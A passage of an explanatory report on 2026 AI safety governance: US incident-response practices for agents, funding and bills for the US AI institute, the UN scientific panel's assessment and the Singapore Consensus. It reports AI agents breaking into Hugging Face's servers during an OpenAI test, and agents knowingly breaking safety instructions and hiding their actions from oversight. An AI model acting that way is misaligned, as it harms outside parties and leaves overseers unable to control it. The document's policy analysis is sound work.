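The accord was a promise by companies, but on 16 October the institute itself published ten voluntary practices for developers, jointly with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. According to Executive Gov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, they cover agents that act without instruction in ways that undermine their operators' rules, controls or safeguards, including those meant to preserve human oversight.

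The practices fall into five phases: preparing, detecting, responding, recovering and reporting. If an AI agent broke into a supplier's server to fetch a file during a developer's tests, staff watching for unexpected activity would notice the intrusion and shut the agent down. They would confirm that they had contained the intrusion before letting the agent resume work, and notify the government.

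The table compares the risks in the main American documents.

| Document | Risks it names | Who or what causes the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Lutnick's list of tasks, June 2025 | Cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons; backdoors and hidden behaviour in adversaries' models | Attackers and foreign states |
| Testing agreements, May 2026 | National security risks in general | Not specified |
| "Super intelligence" order, 29 September | None | None |
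| White House accord, 29 September | Systems that do not work as intended, or that hack in unintended ways | The AI system |
| Announcement of the task force, 4 October | None | None |
| Incident practices, 16 October | Agents that undermine their operators' rules or human oversight | The AI system |

The accord and the institute's technical guidance now covered unauthorised action by models, but the institute's mandate did not. As of late November, NIST had not changed the mandate's examples of "demonstrable risks".

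Some of this work was planned before the summer. In July 2025 the AI Action Plan asked for AI to be included in the government's incident response. NIST held a workshop on the subject, attended by more than 400 people, on 14 May 2026, two months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin of 2 November, announced a report on the discussions. They covered attacks on AI systems and also harm from "misuse, malfunction, or unintended actions".

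NIST wrote its existing incident guidance for conventional software, where the usual problem is an intruder. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* explains that this is not enough because an AI system that nobody has broken into can still cause harm by making an unsafe decision, possibly faster than people can react. NIST was considering a two-part revision. The first part would cover cybersecurity incidents that involve AI, and a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions.

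The summer's events seem to have added a narrower concern with agents that misbehave while developers are training or testing them, which is when the best-known incidents had happened. In May, NIST's consortium of outside organisations had six working groups, on subjects such as evaluation, documentation, and chemical and biological security, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. None was devoted to controlling agents. By October the consortium had a new group on agents' capabilities, monitoring and containment, and its members had commented on the incident practices.

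In 2025 the institute had seen cheating by agents mainly as a measurement problem. It now treated an agent breaking its limits as an incident that the developer should contain and report. It also had staff qualified to study the problem more deeply, including its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's work on alignment. The institute had kept the title "head of AI safety" through both of its name changes.

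### Six times the money, or eight

The UK institute has almost six times the funding of the US institute according to Transformer, and about eight times according to ABC News. The ratios differ because ABC News counts only the $10 million that Congress provided for the US institute in 2026, while Transformer also counts part of a federal loan. The institute is receiving the $10 million loan over two years from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances improvements to government technology. Transformer adds half of it to the money from Congress, for a 2026 total of about $15 million.

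Both ratios imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million, consistent with the £66 million a year that the UK institute reports. The ratio of six is a better comparison of what the two institutes could spend in 2026, and the ratio of eight is better for comparing the funding they can rely on.

The gap in staff is smaller than the gap in funding. The UK institute has more than three times as many people as the US institute, which suggests it also has more money per person. Some of that extra money may go to outside researchers through grants such as the Alignment Project's.

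FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reported that Congress gave the US institute $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years. Over that time, Lutnick added assessing foreign models to its duties. The number of developers with testing agreements also grew from two to at least five, if the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were still in force.

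### The bills in Congress

The Commerce Department created the institute, and a commerce secretary could close it. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, sponsored H.R. 9363, a bill to give the institute a basis in law. This is evidently the bill that Transformer calls the AI Security and Innovation Act. The House science committee approved it unanimously in late June, with $20 million a year for the institute.

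Obernolte thought the institute would eventually need closer to $100 million. He proposed that sum in committee but withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know exactly how much it would need, according to FedScoop. Two people who spoke anonymously to Transformer gave another reason, saying a House rule prevented the bill from authorising more than $20 million. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, would have supported the larger amount.

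Michael Kratsios, the president's top science and technology official, told the committee on 22 July that the institute "can certainly benefit from more resources". He said experts in testing AI could easily earn more in the private sector. The day before the hearing, OpenAI had disclosed its agents' part in the attack on Hugging Face. Obernolte called the incident a "loss of control" and used it as an argument for his bill.

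The bill would also pay for a study of whether to move the institute out of NIST. The unnamed sources told Transformer that some lawmakers had considered putting it under the Department of Energy, War or State. NIST is part of the Commerce Department, which exists to promote economic growth, and that goal can conflict with finding faults in successful products. The Energy Department has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies and long experience in national security work.

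A more ambitious draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million, move the institute out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, and have it license the private organisations that audit AI models. Large developers would have to employ a licensed auditor but could ignore its recommendations. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had not formally introduced the draft by July. Because most Democrats objected to how far it would override state laws, the two were trying to pass parts of it separately.

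After the committee's vote, H.R. 9363 still needed to pass the full House and the Senate, and in November the US institute's annual allocation was still $10 million. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a research organisation, expected only a modest improvement if the bill passed, with the US institute able to do much the same work "a little bit better, and a little bit more". It would be harder to abolish, but officials and companies would still be free to ignore its findings.

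### Independence or influence

Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff were answering informally to a White House office. The AP withheld their names because they feared consequences for current staff, and it did not identify the office. Formally, the institute still reports to the director of NIST.

Critics fear that political appointees could alter or withhold findings on threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons to please AI companies. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, told the Associated Press that she hoped for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts who make policy in the public's interest. Others argue that being closer to the president would give the institute more prominence and perhaps more money.

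The events of the summer give each side some support. The institute had only a marginal role in the decisions about Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6, and an agency can hardly protect anyone if the White House consults it only after making up its mind. But the removal of Burns and the halt to published assessments came before the new arrangement, so the White House could already interfere with the institute while the institute had little influence in return. If the institute reports to the White House, officials there might listen to its testers, but the public might still see none of the results.

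The British experience suggests that an institute can be close to the head of government without being silenced. The UK institute moved to the Cabinet Office in July, and one of its leaders, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. It kept publishing in the months that followed, including an account of its own failure to contain Mythos 5. But the British government announced that move, whereas the American arrangement is informal and the White House has not confirmed it. If an official asked the American institute's staff to soften a finding, Congress might never learn of the request, because the finding would probably not have been public.

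## The United Nations panel and the Singapore Consensus, 2026

When the International AI Safety Report dropped six of its risk chapters in February 2026, Yoshua Bengio partly justified the cut by saying that a United Nations panel would look at broader concerns. That panel published its first assessment on 1 July. Also in July, scientists who had met in Singapore issued a new list of research priorities. Five of the six dropped subjects reappeared in the UN assessment, so not every international assessment had narrowed its scope. But the UN panel gave very little space to biological weapons, which the government institutes and the Report had both treated as a leading danger.

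### Forty experts and a broad mandate

The UN General Assembly created the panel in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members to three-year terms in February 2026 for their expertise in AI and related fields. They come from all five UN regional groups. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) lists two members each from the United States and China and one from Britain. Members serve as individuals and have promised not to take instructions from any government. Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist, co-chair the panel.

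Governments appointed the UN panel's authors, but neither they nor UN officials approve the text. Governments influence the International AI Safety Report at a later stage, through nominated advisers who comment on drafts. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network, a private funder, helped to pay for the panel's work.

The panel's job is to summarise existing research every year without prescribing policy. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told members at their first meeting that their mandate was "intentionally broad" (*Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*). It ranges from frontier systems to AI's existing effects on societies and economies, and it includes AI's benefits. The General Assembly excluded only military uses from the mandate.

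Some observers doubted that such a body could stay independent. Tony Oweke, who had negotiated on AI at the UN for 134 developing countries, argued in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the panel needed both political legitimacy and freedom from political influence. The panel also had little time. Its members first met in March and finished a preliminary report in about three months.

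### The order of risks in the preliminary report

The executive summary starts with harms that AI is already causing: sexual deepfakes and AI-generated child abuse material, then chatbots that reinforce users' dangerous beliefs, then misleading content, then criminals' use of AI in cyberattacks. It then covers the future risks of novices with dangerous skills, loss of control and the concentration of power. The critics at Bletchley in 2023 had wanted roughly this order. The order doesn't reflect severity, since the panel used the word "catastrophic" only for the later group.

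The main text presents eight findings in this order:

1. AI's abilities are growing faster than people's ability to measure or govern them.
2. Only a handful of organisations have trained frontier models.
3. AI's inputs and effects are uneven across countries and languages.
4. Many countries cannot influence how AI develops, even if they can use it.
5. AI is useful only with the right skills, institutions and infrastructure around it.
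6. AI agents require a different kind of governance.
7. AI can weaken people's shared sense of what is true.
8. AI is changing human rights, including children's rights.

The second, third and fourth findings cover market concentration and the global divide, two subjects the International AI Safety Report had dropped without explanation. Loss of control is the first of nine points under the sixth finding. The panel warned that existing oversight cannot reliably detect a model that hides its abilities or intentions.

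Seven chapters on particular fields follow, none longer than about four pages. One covers both cyberattacks and the environment, but its only extended case study is on cyberattacks and Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in its Firefox browser in 2025, and 423 in April 2026 with the help of advanced models.

The panel mentioned biological weapons mainly in a list of subjects on which the evidence is too weak for confident conclusions. It wrote that AI was lowering the expertise needed to make biological agents, but that the extent of the risk remained poorly understood. The panel's mandate excludes military subjects, but that only partly explains how briefly it covered biological weapons, because the mandate still includes attacks by criminals or terrorist groups.

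### What became of the dropped subjects

Human rights have a finding and a chapter, which they share with information and democracy. Most of that chapter is about persuasion, deepfakes and elections. Discrimination gets only a few sentences in each of several places, whereas the January 2025 edition of the Report had a full chapter on bias. The UN panel took over the subject, as Bengio had said it would, but had not yet examined it in the same depth. Privacy also gets only short passages, on mass surveillance and data collection, and copyright gets only a passing mention.

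Inequality received much more attention. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reported that the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, and China 15%. It also reported that employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI had fallen about 15% in relative terms, while Danish data showed almost no effect. The panel took this difference as evidence that national institutions shape AI's effects. But the American figure covers only young workers, so the two studies may not measure the same thing.

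The panel discussed language coverage under both inequality and culture, rather than in a separate chapter. Developers train and test models for only a small fraction of the more than 7,000 languages people speak. In Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". Poor coverage also weakens safeguards, because models are more likely to produce unsafe answers in languages with little training data. Testing a model only in English could therefore make it look safer than it is for much of the world.

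Environmental impact is one of six points in the panel's chapter on security. The panel listed energy and water use, greenhouse gases, demand for minerals, and electronic waste. It gave no measurements but called for standard ways of reporting these effects. The January 2025 edition of the Report covered the subject in far more depth, in a long chapter.

McNeil (2026) argued in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It* that the panel's choice of risks was political despite its scientific mandate. He traced that choice to a long-standing UN view that countries need AI to develop. He pointed out that the panel warned about the power of a few companies while encouraging a spread of AI that would depend on those companies' investment. The panel's text gives him some support, since it comes close to prescribing policy when it suggests ways to attract private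 money and mentions a proposed Global Fund on AI. His objection applies less to the findings on child abuse or cyberattacks, which do not depend on a view about development.

### The Singapore Consensus and its additions

The Singapore Consensus lists problems that researchers should work on. Singapore's government brought scientists together to draw up the first version in April 2025, and more than 100 people from 13 countries met to revise it on 18 and 19 May 2026. They included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei, and staff of the British, Japanese and South Korean institutes. Nobody from the US institute is on the list of contributors.

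*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) is a research agenda, so it can give little space to a serious harm that needs little new research. It notes that the science of preventing AI-generated child abuse images is already fairly mature, and that the main obstacle is getting companies to adopt it. Loss of control needs more basic research, such as tests that still work when a model detects that it is being tested. The agenda also excludes research on policy, so readers can infer little about how much the contributors worry about a subject it omits, such as market concentration.

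The three parts of the 2025 edition of the Singapore Consensus covered assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling them after release. The 2026 edition adds a fourth, societal resilience, which means preparing society for failures and misuse that are not prevented. It says a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention alone is not enough, and cites cyberattacks, sexual images made without consent, and suicides in which chatbots had supported people's harmful beliefs. The topic was not new, and the 2026 edition describes drawing it out into a section of its own.

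They were most alarmed about biology, and concluded that a major attack using AI "may be possible within months or years". They based this on two facts: several developers could no longer rule out a high risk that their models would help someone make a biological weapon, and other developers were close to releasing similar models with open weights. That is a strong conclusion to draw from an inability to rule something out. The UN panel had found the evidence on the subject inconclusive that same month.

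The other large addition is a companion report on AI agents, with ten principles for managing them. One is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task requires. A software company that followed this principle would have given its overnight agent no way to reach a supplier's server. The stated reasons for the companion report were that companies had released many more agents in 2025, with greater autonomy, and that doubts about the agents' reliability were discouraging other companies from using them. The second, commercial reason fits the Singaporean government's hope that safety research will speed up adoption.

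The participants had made agents a main theme by May, two months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so they were not responding to the breach.

### Evidence, mandates and governments

The table compares the UN panel's preliminary report and the Singapore Consensus with the February edition of the International AI Safety Report. The Singapore Consensus translates its research problems into seven policy areas, which are the easiest part to compare.

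| Subject | The Report, February 2026 | UN panel, July 2026 | Singapore Consensus, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Own chapter | Part of a chapter, with a long case study | One of seven areas |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Own chapter | Mainly a gap in the evidence | One of seven areas |
| Loss of control | Longest risk section | First point under AI agents | One of seven areas |
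| Emotional harm from chatbots | Part of the chapter on human autonomy | Part of a chapter, with a case study | One of seven areas |
| Discrimination | Partly under reliability | Short passages under human rights | Not among the areas |
| Inequality between countries | No chapter | Two of eight findings | Not among the areas |
| Language coverage | No chapter | Part of a finding and of a chapter | One problem within testing |
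| Environmental cost | No chapter | One point in a chapter | Not among the areas |

Newer evidence explains some of the differences from the February edition, which, for example, came out before Mythos Preview. But the UN panel and the Singapore group published in the same month, with the same research available, and still disagreed about how much attention biology, inequality and the environment deserved. Their mandates explain this disagreement better, because the General Assembly had asked for a broad account of opportunities and harms, while the Singapore group was looking for technical problems that laboratories could solve.

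The influence of governments is hard to separate from the influence of the mandates, because governments wrote them. Developing countries have a majority in the General Assembly, so the UN panel's emphasis on inequality is unsurprising. Singaporean officials helped to write the Consensus and staffed its secretariat. But sponsorship doesn't explain everything, because all three documents treat loss of control as a serious risk even though the governments behind them have different interests.

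That agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears, because the documents share people and sources. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the Singapore steering committee. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, a national research programme, belongs to the UN panel and contributed to the Consensus. Stephen Clare, a lead writer of the Report, also contributed to the Consensus. The Consensus describes itself as a complement to the Report, built partly from its research proposals. The UN panel repeatedly cited the Report's February edition and reused its phrase "evidence dilemma". The disagreements over biology and inequality are more revealing, since they arose despite this overlap.

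### The panel's first brief

The UN panel had planned short briefs between its annual reports and had named the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance among the likely subjects. The first brief, published on 21 September, covered the Hugging Face breach. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced the brief as world leaders gathered in New York. The breach clearly changed the order in which the panel took up its subjects.

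Bengio said in the announcement that loss of control requires a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. He said all three had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". The agents were in fact taking part in a test at OpenAI, but the company they broke into was real.

The panel drew two lessons from the breach. The simpler one was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity, which better practice could correct. The other was that current training can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing. If so, stronger barriers may work only until agents understand them well enough to plan around them. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also did not take uncertainty as evidence that AI would remain controllable.

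The UN panel also defines loss of control more broadly than the Report, which requires that regaining control be difficult or impossible. The panel's definition requires only that people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous system. If an agent operated outside its limits for three days before anyone noticed, and staff then shut it down within an hour, the incident might meet the panel's definition but not the Report's. Some of the apparent increase in concern between February and September may therefore come from the change of definition.

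The next annual report from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is due in time for a meeting of governments in New York in May 2027, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page.
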